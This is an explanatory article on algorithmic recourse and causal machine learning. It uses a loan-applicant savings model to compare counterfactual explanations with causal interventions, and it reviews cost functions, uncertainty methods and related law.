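# Algorithmic Recourse, Causal Bandits and Causal Reinforcement Learning: Fairness and Robustness Beyond Classification

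## What are algorithmic recourse, causal bandits and causal models?

Algorithmic recourse, causal bandits and causal reinforcement learning are areas of machine learning research that deal with actions. Recourse means the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one, such as building up savings after a bank's software has refused them a loan. In a causal bandit or causal reinforcement learning problem, the software tries options, records the results and uses them to choose better next time. All three areas rely on causal models, which describe what would happen if somebody changed something, whereas an ordinary predictive model only describes which things tend to occur together.

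Most research on causal fairness and robustness concerns a simpler task, classification, in which a program sorts cases into categories such as "will repay" and "will not repay". Researchers represent people as a fixed set of records and ask whether the program treats each record properly. Definitions of fairness and robustness that work well for classification can be incomplete once somebody acts on the result.

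### A loan applicant and a savings equation

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a person who earns $75,000 a year, has $25,000 in the bank, and whose loan application a bank has just turned down. Call the salary X1 and the bank balance X2. People in this example save 30% of their salary, so the balance depends on the salary:

X2 = 0.3·X1 + U2

The noise term U2 stands for everything else that affects the balance, such as thrift, an inheritance or a broken boiler, and the bank does not observe it. No other variable in the example causes the salary, so its equation is X1 = U1. The two equations make up a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each variable from its direct causes and an unobserved noise term. A causal graph is a diagram that shows only which variables directly cause which. Here it has a single arrow, from X1 to X2.

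This example is simplified, since nobody's bank balance is a fixed share of one year's pay, but it shows that a causal equation, unlike an ordinary one, has a direction. In algebra, one could rearrange the savings equation to compute the salary from the balance. The rearranged equation is false as a causal claim, because depositing money does not increase anyone's salary.

Data alone often cannot reveal that direction. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The time of year affects both how long a farmer runs a sprinkler and how much it rains, and the sprinkler and the rain both make the pavement slippery. A second graph with some arrows reversed, so that slipperiness causes rain, implies exactly the same statistical independences as the sensible one. Only knowledge from outside the data (here, common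 sense about weather) can rule it out.

### Observing, intervening and counterfactuals

Suppose the bank searches its files for people with a balance of $28,000. On average, they earn more than people with a balance of $25,000, because higher pay leads to higher savings. Observing the balance therefore gives the bank evidence about salary.

Now suppose a relative gives the applicant $3,000. The balance is again $28,000, but the salary is still $75,000. The gift is an intervention, an outside action that sets or shifts a variable. Setting the balance is written do(X2 = 28,000). In the model, this replaces the equation for X2 with the constant 28,000, which deletes the arrow from X1 to X2, and leaves every other equation unchanged.

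The sprinkler example gives the same point in probabilities. Write T for the time of year, D for the sprinkler's running time, R for rain and S for slipperiness. The graph splits their joint distribution into one factor per variable, each depending only on that variable's direct causes:

p(t, d, r, s) = p(t) · p(d | t) · p(r | t) · p(s | d, r)

If the farmer sets the running time by hand, the factor p(d | t) drops out, because the season no longer has any influence on the sprinkler:

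p(t, r, s | do(d)) = p(t) · p(r | t) · p(s | d, r)

Someone who sees the sprinkler running for ten minutes learns something about the season, and therefore about the rain, while someone who switches it on for ten minutes learns nothing about either. The season is a confounder (a common cause of two variables) because it affects both the sprinkler's running time and the slipperiness of the pavement. If a confounder is unobserved, the association between the two variables is an inaccurate measure of the causal effect.

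Interventions in this sense describe a population. If U2 averages zero, then raising everyone's salary to $85,000 would produce an average balance of $25,500. But the applicant wants to know what their own balance would be at that salary. The answer is a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same individual under a different action or attribute, with the noise terms held fixed. The calculation has three steps.

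1. Abduction: work out the applicant's noise term from what the bank knows. 0.3 × 75,000 = 22,500, and the actual balance is 25,000, so U2 = 2,500.
2. Action: set X1 to 85,000 and leave the savings equation alone.
3. Prediction: compute the balance again with the same noise term. X2 = 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The answer is $2,500 above the population average because the applicant saves slightly more than most people on the same pay, and the calculation assumes they would continue to do so. In general, if F stands for the model's equations and F_A for the equations after an action A, the counterfactual version of a person x is F_A(F⁻¹(x)). F⁻¹ recovers the noise from x, and F_A uses that noise to calculate the result of the action.

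Karimi and colleagues state that this requires fully known equations and no hidden confounders. The equations must also be invertible, so that each set of observed values corresponds to exactly one set of noise values. These are strong assumptions, and a hidden confounder can make the prediction wrong. Suppose richer parents help their children into better-paid jobs and also give them money, so that people who earn $10,000 more have $5,000 more in the bank, of which only $3,000 comes from saving out of salary. An analyst who did not know about the parents would attribute the whole $5,000 to pay and predict a balance of $30,000 after the raise, when the true figure is $28,000.

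Using a counterfactual to recommend an action also assumes that the equations that held in the past will continue to hold. This is because a counterfactual is about the past ("what would my balance have been?"), whereas the applicant wants to know what to do next.

### Recourse, and what the law gives a rejected applicant

Researchers have defined recourse in several overlapping ways. In *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022) collect definitions that range from a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model to a systematic process for reversing unfavourable decisions. They trace the overlap to two questions a rejected mortgage applicant might ask, "Why was I rejected?" and "What can I do to get the loan in future?" They make the first more precise by asking what profile would have received the loan, and the second by asking what actions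 would have led the applicant to develop that profile.

When someone asks for the reason behind a decision, a common answer is a counterfactual explanation, the nearest set of feature values that would have received the favourable decision. To produce one, the bank only needs to know how its classifier turns inputs into decisions. To give advice, it also needs to know how the inputs affect each other in the world, for instance that a raise tends to increase savings. This is much harder to learn, and the survey found that most of the more than fifty technical papers it covered worked on explanations.

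The law, too, mostly requires reasons. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, which lenders give in an adverse-action notice. A lender could give "insufficient savings" as a reason without saying what balance would have sufficed. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interpreted that right on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, which arose when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied",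 a phrase from the ruling quoted in *Computer says no*, a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray. A formula alone is not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result can be, according to the law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. These include software for judging creditworthiness, as confirmed in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from the leasing industry's trade body, Leaseurope. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation of July 2026, published on the EU's law database,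 EUR-Lex, postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk. The right probably has no practical effect before then. The European Commission took that view when the postponement was still a proposal, in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

None of these provisions creates a right to workable advice. The CJEU's ruling comes closest, since an account of how far different data would have changed the result is similar to a counterfactual explanation. But even if the bank tells the applicant that a balance of $30,000 would have been enough, the applicant still does not know whether saving another $5,000 is the easiest way to get a loan or whether a modest raise would work with less effort. The provisions also do not oblige the bank to approve an applicant who comes back with $30,000, and by then it may be using a different classifier.

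### Bandits and reinforcement learning

In recourse the person acts and the classifier usually stays fixed, whereas in a bandit problem a learning algorithm acts. It repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward of that option only. The options are called arms, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. For example, a lender might have three versions of a payment reminder, which are the arms. Each month it sends one version to each borrower and sees whether the borrower pays on time, which is the reward. It never sees the counterfactual outcomes, which are what the same borrower would have done with a different version.

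Regret measures what the learner loses by not choosing the best option. Say the three letters lead to on-time payment 70%, 80% and 85% of the time. A lender that sends the first letter 100 times can expect 15 fewer on-time payments than if it had sent the third. Those 15 payments are its cumulative regret, which sums the loss over all rounds:

cumulative regret after n rounds = n·μ* − (μ(a1) + μ(a2) + … + μ(an))

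Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(at) is the average reward of the arm chosen in round t. Simple regret measures only the loss from the final choice. If the lender runs a pilot and then permanently adopts the second letter, its simple regret is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 per letter, regardless of the losses during the pilot. When every trial affects a real borrower, losses during the trials matter too, so a learner has to balance trying uncertain arms against using the one that looks best so far. In a low-stakes pilot, only the final choice may matter.

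In causal terms, pulling an arm is an intervention, and its average reward is the expected outcome under do(X = x). A causal bandit represents these interventions on a causal graph. An ordinary bandit algorithm would test each of the lender's letters separately. But if the lender knows that letters affect payment only through whether the borrower opens them, it can use data on how openers and non-openers of one letter behave to help estimate the effect of another, provided nothing unobserved influences both opening and paying.

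A policy is a rule that maps what is known about a situation to an action. For example, a policy could be to send the second letter to anyone who has missed a payment and the third to everyone else.

The lender's letters are a simple case because each round starts afresh. Often an action also changes the situation in which the next action is taken, and the standard description of such problems is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, when a bank lends to the same customers year after year, the state is a customer's credit record, the action is to lend or refuse, and the reward is the bank's profit. The record improves or worsens depending on whether the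 customer repays.

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to find a good policy for such a process from experience, usually without knowing the transition probabilities. A good policy yields a high total reward over time, typically with later rewards discounted, so it may include actions that bring a loss now but lead to a better state later.

A reinforcement learning algorithm has little need of a causal model when it learns only from its own trials, because by choosing its own actions it is already running experiments. It does need one when it learns from records of other people's decisions. For example, past loan officers may have lent to customers who made a good impression in person, without noting the impression in the files. The impression is then a hidden confounder, and loans in the files will look safer than they would be if software granted them using the files alone.

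### Fairness and robustness before anyone acts

The best-known causal definition of fairness for classifiers is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed in 2017. It concerns a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which decisions should not discriminate. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different. Formally, write A for the protected attribute, X for the other features and Ŷ(A←a) for the prediction when A is set to a and the noise terms stay fixed. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a, every outcome y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

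P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The condition to the right of the vertical bar is the same on both sides. It represents the abduction step, which infers the real person's noise terms. The definition compares probabilities because the features often do not determine the noise exactly.

Suppose that employers pay members of the loan applicant's ethnic group $5,000 less for the same work. Setting the attribute to the other group raises the applicant's salary to $80,000, and the savings equation then gives a balance of 0.3 × 80,000 + 2,500 = $26,500. Counterfactual fairness requires the bank to give this imagined applicant the same answer as the real one. Deleting ethnicity from the application form would not achieve that, because ethnicity affects both remaining features. A predictor is sure to satisfy this requirement if it uses only quantities that the protected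 attribute does not influence. In this example those are the noise terms, which the bank would have to infer, so applying the criterion depends heavily on having the right causal model.

A classifier h is usually called robust at an input x if small changes to x do not flip the decision, meaning that h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x. If a clerk types the applicant's balance as $25,010, the bank's decision should not change. No useful classifier can meet this requirement everywhere, because people on opposite sides of the decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Researchers therefore measure how many inputs meet it, or how much each input can change before the decision flips.

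Both definitions describe a classifier at a single moment, when the bank makes one decision. The person does not respond to the decision, and what happens to them afterwards is outside the problem. Both definitions also take the data as given, although in reality someone had to lend money to find out who repays.

Recourse lets applicants respond to a decision by deliberately changing their features. They need those changes to flip the decision, so a classifier whose output stays the same when features change does not give them the robustness they want. They want advice that still works if a figure in the file was slightly wrong or the bank has since updated its classifier. Counterfactual fairness compares the decisions that two versions of a person receive, but it does not limit the effort each would need to reverse a refusal.

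A bandit learner chooses which data to collect instead of starting with an existing dataset. Collecting the data affects people, since the lender has to send somebody the 70% letter to discover that it is the worst. The algorithm can therefore distribute its trials unfairly even if its final policy is fair. Robustness changes as well, because an error in the causal graph can lead the learner to stop testing the best arm.

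Reinforcement learning involves a sequence of decisions rather than one, so treating people alike at the moment of decision is not enough for fairness. Two borrowers can receive the same loan on the same terms, but one may belong to a group whose employers cut jobs first in a downturn. If that borrower loses their job and defaults, they will apply for their next loan with a worse credit record.

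## How does a causal model change the advice given to a rejected applicant?

The bank that refused the applicant a loan adds their salary, X1, to five times their balance, X2, and lends if the total reaches $225,000:

X1 + 5·X2 ≥ 225,000

With a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, the applicant has a total of $200,000, which is $25,000 too low. They could close the gap in many ways, and software that gives advice has to select one. Researchers have formulated this choice as three different optimisation problems: finding the nearest profile that would get the loan, the easiest change to the person's features, or the easiest intervention. Only the last uses a causal model.

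### Nearest profiles and cheapest changes

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people statements such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." To find one for a person with features x, a program looks for the profile x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where f is the classifier, y′ is the output the person wants and d measures the distance between two profiles. In practice the program replaces the constraint with a penalty, λ(f(x′) − y′)², and raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. As a distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features after dividing each by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature usually varies between people. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two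 features, which are easier to understand.

The loan applicant would have been approved with either a balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000, with no other change. An extra $5,000 in the balance is enough because the classifier weights each dollar of balance five times as heavily as a dollar of salary.

Nothing in this problem prevents the program from suggesting that somebody become younger or change their race. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restricted the search to things a person can do:

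minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here, a is a list of changes to the features, +1 is approval, and A(x) is the set of changes that are feasible for this person. For example, a person can gain a PhD but not lose one, and can only have a whole number of credit cards. Integer programming can solve this problem exactly for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Ustun and colleagues run the search repeatedly to produce a flipset, a list of options that each change a different combination of features.

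An exact search can also prove that a person has no options at all. Ustun and colleagues trained several classifiers on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. Some left part of the rejected group with no feasible route to approval, although others were almost as accurate and gave everyone a route. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. A lender could fix this by recording only recent defaults.

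The feasibility limits make no difference to the loan applicant, who can in principle raise both their salary and their balance. The advice is still to raise the balance to $30,000 or the salary to $100,000.

### When changing one feature changes another

In both problems, the new profile is the old one with only the recommended changes. This is correct only if changing one feature leaves all the others unchanged, an assumption researchers call independently manipulable features. Wachter and colleagues include it in their definition of a counterfactual explanation, with the clause "and all other variables had remained constant". They concede that this is naive, but accept it because people can use the explanations to look for mistakes in their files, where a mistake in one entry does not alter the others, and because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public.

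The point about mistakes seems right for mechanical checks of a file, but Wachter and colleagues also want their explanations to help people get a different decision in future. For that, applicants need to know what will happen if they act. Karimi and colleagues argue that leaving out the causal model still involves a causal assumption, either that no feature affects any other or that people can hold the remaining features fixed without effort.

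Ustun and colleagues noticed that someone who follows a flipset can still be refused if they unknowingly change a feature it does not mention. They suggested listing the features that must stay the same or building in a safety margin. But keeping a feature the same can be difficult or absurd. If the applicant's salary rose to $100,000, they would have to get rid of $7,500 in extra savings to keep their balance at $25,000.

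Karimi and colleagues' alternative is to search over interventions:

minimise cost(A; x) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x), x_A = F_A(F⁻¹(x)) and A feasible

The classifier is now h, and x_A is the counterfactual profile of the same person after action A, computed by abduction, action and prediction. A raise of δ dollars adds 0.3δ to the applicant's balance, so the bank's total rises by δ + 5 × 0.3δ = 2.5δ. The total must rise by $25,000, so δ is $10,000. This brings the salary to $85,000, the balance to $28,000 and the total to exactly $225,000, with no margin for error.

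| Advice | Salary afterwards | Balance afterwards | Bank's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the balance to $30,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise the salary to $100,000 | $100,000 | $32,500 | $262,500 |
| Raise the salary to $85,000 | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

Saving another $5,000 is also an intervention that works, so the search has to choose whichever change is smaller. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the range of that feature in the data. Salaries vary much more than balances, so the $10,000 raise counts as about half as large a change as the $5,000 in savings. The raise counts as the smaller change whenever the range of salaries is more than twice the range of balances. If changes were measured in dollars, the causal method would recommend saving $5,000, as the non-causal methods do.

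Karimi and colleagues also proved when advice taken directly from a counterfactual explanation gives a person the predicted profile. In general, this happens if and only if the features the person changes have no descendants (features affected directly or through a chain of effects) other than those the person also sets by hand. The proof compares the features one by one. Features that are not downstream of the action stay as they were, while those downstream change with their causes, except in special cases such as an equation that is flat over the relevant range.

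The balance has no descendants, so raising it to $30,000 has exactly the predicted result. The salary has one, so raising it to $100,000 leads to a profile that the non-causal method did not predict. In this case the bank still approves the loan, but the applicant has had to raise their salary by $15,000 more than necessary.

The intervention that takes the least effort also never takes more effort than a feasible, successful action drawn from a counterfactual explanation. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the causal search includes that action among its options. The guarantee holds only if the causal model is right.

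Side effects can also work against the applicant. In an example from *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026), a lender approves a cash loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1, on an arbitrary scale. The applicant has an income of 1, spends 0.5 and can change only their income. An analyst who assumes that features can be changed independently would tell them to raise their income to 1.5.

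Now suppose that people spend a fraction α of any extra income. If income rises by δ, spending rises by αδ, and the condition for approval becomes

(1 + δ) − (0.5 + αδ) ≥ 1, so δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − α)

At α = 0.6, income must rise by 1.25, two and a half times what the analyst recommended. An applicant who followed the analyst's advice would earn 1.5, spend 0.8 and be refused again, because the difference is only 0.7. If α is 1 or more, spending rises at least as fast as income, so no raise is enough, yet the non-causal method would still recommend 0.5. This failure is more serious than the one in the savings example because the applicant makes the effort and is still refused.

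### Calculating the effects of an action

The savings example has only two features, but the same calculation works for larger models in which each feature is a function of its direct causes plus a noise term, Xi = fi(pai) + Ui. These are called additive-noise models, and pai stands for the direct causes ("parents") of feature i. Karimi and colleagues give the following formula for the value of a feature after an action:

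x′i = xi + δi, if the person sets feature i

x′i = xi + fi(pa′i) − fi(pai), otherwise

The dashes mark values after the action. A program works through the graph from causes to effects, so it already has the new values of a feature's causes when it reaches that feature. The noise term does not appear because it is the same before and after the action, so it cancels out. In practice a bank would have to estimate the functions fi from data.

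The formula describes hard interventions, such as do(X2 = 28,000), which cut a feature off from its usual causes. An additive intervention pushes the feature up or down while its causes continue to act on it:

x′i = xi + δi + fi(pa′i) − fi(pai)

with δi = 0 for any feature the person leaves alone. The two formulas give the same balance if the applicant's salary stays the same, but not if the salary changes too. Suppose the applicant gets a $5,000 raise and also wants to add enough to their balance to qualify, which means reaching $29,000. The raise supplies $1,500 of the extra $4,000 through ordinary saving, so under an additive intervention the applicant has to find only $2,500. A hard intervention sets the balance to $29,000 directly, and the cost function then counts the whole $4,000 as effort.

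Additive interventions are more realistic here, since a gift from a relative doesn't give the applicant a reason to stop saving. Sometimes they are the only possibility. Injected insulin, for example, adds to what a patient's body produces without switching off the body's own regulation. By contrast, a farmer who builds a climate-controlled greenhouse cuts the link between altitude and temperature. Someone has to decide which kind of intervention each action is before the search begins, because the causal model does not contain that information.

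Causal links also affect which features count as changeable. If no feature influenced any other, a feature that a person could not act on would never change. In a causal model it can change as a result of something else they do. Karimi and colleagues therefore divide features into three types:

- Immutable features, such as race, must stay the same. The search also has to leave their causes alone, so if race is immutable then birthplace is too.
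- Mutable but non-actionable features, such as a credit score, can change only through their causes. Nobody can set their own credit score, but it may respond to higher savings.
- Actionable features, such as a bank balance, are open to direct change, sometimes with conditions. Age can only go up, for example, and a patient may be able to have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control.

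### A test on German credit records

Karimi and colleagues tried their method on part of German Credit, a public dataset of bank customers. They used four features: sex, age, credit amount and repayment period. In their causal graph, sex and age affect the amount, and the amount affects the repayment period. They fitted linear equations for these effects to the data. The search could raise a person's age or change the amount, but the repayment period could change only as a result of a change in the amount.

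One of the customers was a 32-year-old man with $1,938 of credit over 24 months, whom the classifier had marked as risky. The non-causal method recommended that he wait six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which in the causal model also shortens the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure, the causal recommendation took 42% less effort.

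Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the non-causal advice was on average 39% ± 24% more costly when the classifier was a logistic regression and 65% ± 8% when it was a decision tree. These differences are large, but they were calculated within a model. None of the 50 people carried out any advice, and whether the lower-cost actions would really have changed the decision depends on the fitted equations.

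The numbers also depend on counting each year of waiting as effort. The 42% saving in effort requires borrowing $800 less to count as about as much effort as waiting two and a half years. That may be reasonable for someone who wants a new kitchen, but it is probably wrong for someone who can't get to work because their car has broken down.

### Who decides how much an action costs?

So far, the researchers who write the software have mostly chosen how to measure the size of a change, and their choice can change the advice completely. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what each student would have needed for an average prediction. For one student, with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, ordinary squared distance gave a grade average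 of 8.4, which is impossible, and an exam score of 20.6. When they divided each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the result for the same student and network was an exam score of 34.9 with no change in grades.

Ustun and colleagues measure effort in percentiles of the population. One of their cost functions takes the largest percentile shift in any feature, so a cost of 0.25 means the person must move at least 25 percentiles in some feature. Another treats changes near the top as harder, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as about 6.6 times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th. Percentiles make dollars and years comparable, but by default a shift of one percentile counts as equally difficult in every feature. Ustun and colleagues suggest an expert could adjust this.

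Adding a causal graph does not remove the need for such a choice. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study additive interventions that spread through a linear causal graph, and assume that effort grows with the square of the change. Their software recommends the action with the best balance of score against effort. If each feature j has its own cost cj, the recommended change is

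aj = κ·gj / (2cj)

where gj is the total effect on the score of raising feature j by one unit, including effects through other features, and κ sets how much weight the score has relative to effort. With the bank's rule, g is 2.5 for the salary and 5 for the balance. The causal model determines gj, but somebody has to supply cj, and halving it doubles the recommended change.

In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) tested with 362 participants whether these measures match what people find difficult. Whether participants accepted a piece of advice did not correlate with its distance from their current situation. Their willingness to act on it was highest at the smallest possible distance and otherwise roughly constant. This gives some support to recommending the nearest option, but suggests that distance is a poor guide for ranking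 the rest.

Part of the explanation may be that people differ. *INSPIRE*, a method from 2024, is based on the objection that a single cost function for all users is unrealistic, because users are willing to act on different features. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) lets each person rule out some features and put weights on the others. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 41 participants considered realistic credit applications over two days, and a model with personalised costs predicted which explanations they would prefer with 84.37% accuracy. This result is encouraging, but the sample was small and preferences between explanations don't measure effort.

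Another approach is to ask people which of two features would be easier to change and to work out costs from many such answers. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) does this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking with scores. Each feature i has an ease score βi, and the probability that someone judges feature i easier to change than feature j is

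e^βi / (e^βi + e^βj)

The cost of a feature is then −βi. If three quarters of people say that saving more would be easier than getting a raise, the two costs differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. The scores apply to whole features, so they do not by themselves measure how much harder it is to save $10,000 than $5,000.

*An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had seriously benchmarked cost functions before, either computationally or from a human perspective. It proposes four metrics for checking whether a cost function meets the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model did best, but only when large language models supplied extra comparisons in place of human respondents. Language models can supply far more comparisons than a survey practically could, but a bank that used such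 a cost function would be relying on a language model's judgement of what its customers find hard. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing recourse methods, still measures the burden of advice more simply, by Euclidean distance and the number of features changed.

Even a well-designed cost function can include only what the bank knows. For instance, an applicant with young children may be unable to take on extra shifts, and the application form may not ask about childcare. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) describes an experiment with this kind of gap. Participants played career counsellors who chose courses for students whose internship applications had been rejected. They could see the timetable, but the software that generated the explanations did not take it into account.

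Some participants received a counterfactual explanation and others received reason codes, a list of the features that had counted most against the student. Both groups got students accepted at similar rates. But when the recommended courses fitted badly with the timetable, students advised by participants with counterfactual explanations were accepted later. Offering two counterfactuals led to a higher acceptance rate than reason codes but did not remove the delay. Participants liked reason codes least in all the experiments, so asking people which advice they prefer may not show which helps them most.

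## Can the effect of advice be predicted when the causal model is not fully known?

The advice to raise the salary to $85,000 relied on the savings equation, which a real bank would have to estimate. Even unlimited data may not be enough to predict what an action will do for one person. Plečko and colleagues show this with two models of the same situation. In both, X is 0 before a person acts and 1 afterwards. The action affects a feature, W, and the classifier approves anyone whose W is at least 1. The noise term U follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.

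Model A: W = X + U

Model B: W = X + U if X = 0, and W = X − U if X = 1

Suppose X records whether someone has taken a budgeting course, and W is a credit score on an arbitrary scale. Under both models, scores average 0 among people who have not taken the course and 1 among people who have. The spread is also the same, because a bell curve centred on zero looks the same when flipped. A randomised trial could not distinguish the models either, because the average gain would be 1 under both.

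A person with X = 0 and W = 0.5 has U = 0.5. If they take the course, their score rises to 1.5 under Model A, which is enough for approval, but stays at 0.5 under Model B. The average gain is the same in both models, but in Model A everyone gains one point, whereas in Model B people with low scores gain most and anyone who starts above 0.5 loses points. A researcher would need to see the same person's score with and without the course, all else being equal, to find out which model is true.

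In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) concluded from an example of this kind that if an action affects other features, guaranteeing that it will work in general requires knowing the true structural equations, whatever the amount or type of data available. The bank can therefore promise the loan applicant that saving another $5,000 will be enough, but not that a salary of $85,000 will, because a raise also affects the balance.

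### Allowing for many possible equations

Karimi and colleagues proposed two ways of giving advice without that guarantee. Both require the correct causal graph and no hidden confounders.

One method assumes that each feature is some function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. This rules out Model B, where the course reverses the effect of the noise, although no data could show that Model B is wrong. The function itself remains unknown, so the program considers many at once. It uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves, and gives more weight to curves that fit the data well. Each curve implies a different noise term for the applicant and therefore a different balance after a raise. The program samples a large number of these possible balances, runs the classifier on each resulting profile and averages the scores. It accepts an action only if

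average score ≥ 0.5 + γ · (standard deviation of the scores)

where 0.5 is the score needed for approval and γ sets the safety margin. With γ = 0, the average only has to reach the threshold. A larger γ makes the advice safer but usually more demanding.

The same rule can be applied to the bank's total. Suppose the bank estimates that people save 30% of any extra salary, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A raise of δ then adds 2.5δ to the total on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25δ. The applicant needs another $25,000, so with γ = 2 the condition is

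2.5δ − 2 × 0.25δ ≥ 25,000

which gives a raise of $12,500 instead of $10,000. For the additional effort, the applicant gets advice that still works if they save only 20% of the raise.

### Using the average effect on similar people

The other method assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates the average result of an action among people who match the applicant on every feature that the action cannot affect. It ignores the current values of the features that would change, because using them would require knowing the individual's noise terms. Observational data are enough to estimate this average if there are no hidden confounders.

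The method gives someone deciding whether to take the budgeting course a 50% chance of approval under both models, because half of the people who take it score above 1. This figure is correct for the group, but it cannot be used to tell which half the person belongs to.

This method would give the loan applicant more demanding advice. It ignores the fact that their balance is $2,500 above the norm for their salary, and finds the salary at which an average saver would qualify, which is $90,000. The applicant would therefore aim for a raise of $15,000 when $10,000 would be enough. The advice can also be too lenient. A person with the same salary but only $20,000 in the bank would need to earn $95,000, so they would still be refused after following advice to reach $90,000.

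Karimi and colleagues tested both methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features, including education, income and savings. They wrote the equations themselves, loosely modelling them on the German credit data. They gave each method the graph and a sample of applicants, then used the true equations to check whether its advice worked. They also tested simpler methods that estimate one equation per feature and treat it as correct. The table shows how often the advice worked for three types of classifier. The last column gives the average size of the recommended change for the linear classifier, as a percentage of the features' ranges.

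| Method | Linear classifier | Neural network | Random forest | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| One linear equation per feature | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| One fitted curve per feature | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Distribution over equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average for similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

The simpler methods probably did badly with the linear classifier because a search for the easiest action stops as soon as it reaches the decision boundary. If the program overestimates the action's effect even slightly, the applicant falls short of the boundary. Considering many equations solved this problem, but made the recommended changes about 14% larger than those based on the true equations. Averaging over similar people made them 50% larger.

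The loan simulation suited the first method because most of its equations had additive, normally distributed noise. In a smaller simulation without additive noise, the first method's success rate fell to 95%, while averaging over similar people worked every time.

### Bounds when there are hidden confounders

Both methods can go wrong if an unobserved factor, such as parents' wealth, affects several features. Von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues allow for such factors by calculating a range of possible results instead of a single prediction (*Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, 2021). Their method requires each feature to have a limited number of possible values, such as "high" and "low".

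Suppose people either take the budgeting course or don't, and their finances are either good or bad. However complicated the unobserved noise is, it can only divide people into four types here: those whose finances are good either way, bad either way, good only with the course, or good only without it. Nobody knows how common each type is, so the program finds the lowest and highest chance of success among all the mixtures of types that would reproduce the observed data. Linear programming can find these limits exactly because the data and the chance of success are both linear in the proportions of the types.

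Suppose finances are good for 80% of people who took the course and 40% of people who did not. If there is no hidden confounder, the course must make the difference for at least 40% of people, the gap between the two groups, and at most 60%, the share whose finances are bad without it. So for a person who has not taken the course and has bad finances, the chance that it would help is between 67% (0.4/0.6) and 100%. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest recommending the easiest action for which the lower limit exceeds 50%, and the course meets that threshold.

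If organised people are more likely both to take the course and to have good finances, the range in this example widens to between 0% and 100%, because the data contain no information about how people who skipped the course would have responded to it. The range can be narrower if an expert can rule out a hidden common cause for certain pairs of features, but the optimisation problem then becomes nonlinear and harder to solve.

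Von Kügelgen and colleagues report only preliminary experiments, in which some actions had a lower limit above 50% despite hidden confounders. The number of types also grows very quickly. A feature with three possible values and two causes, each with three values, has 3⁹ = 19,683 types, so the method is practical only for small problems.

### When the graph is uncertain

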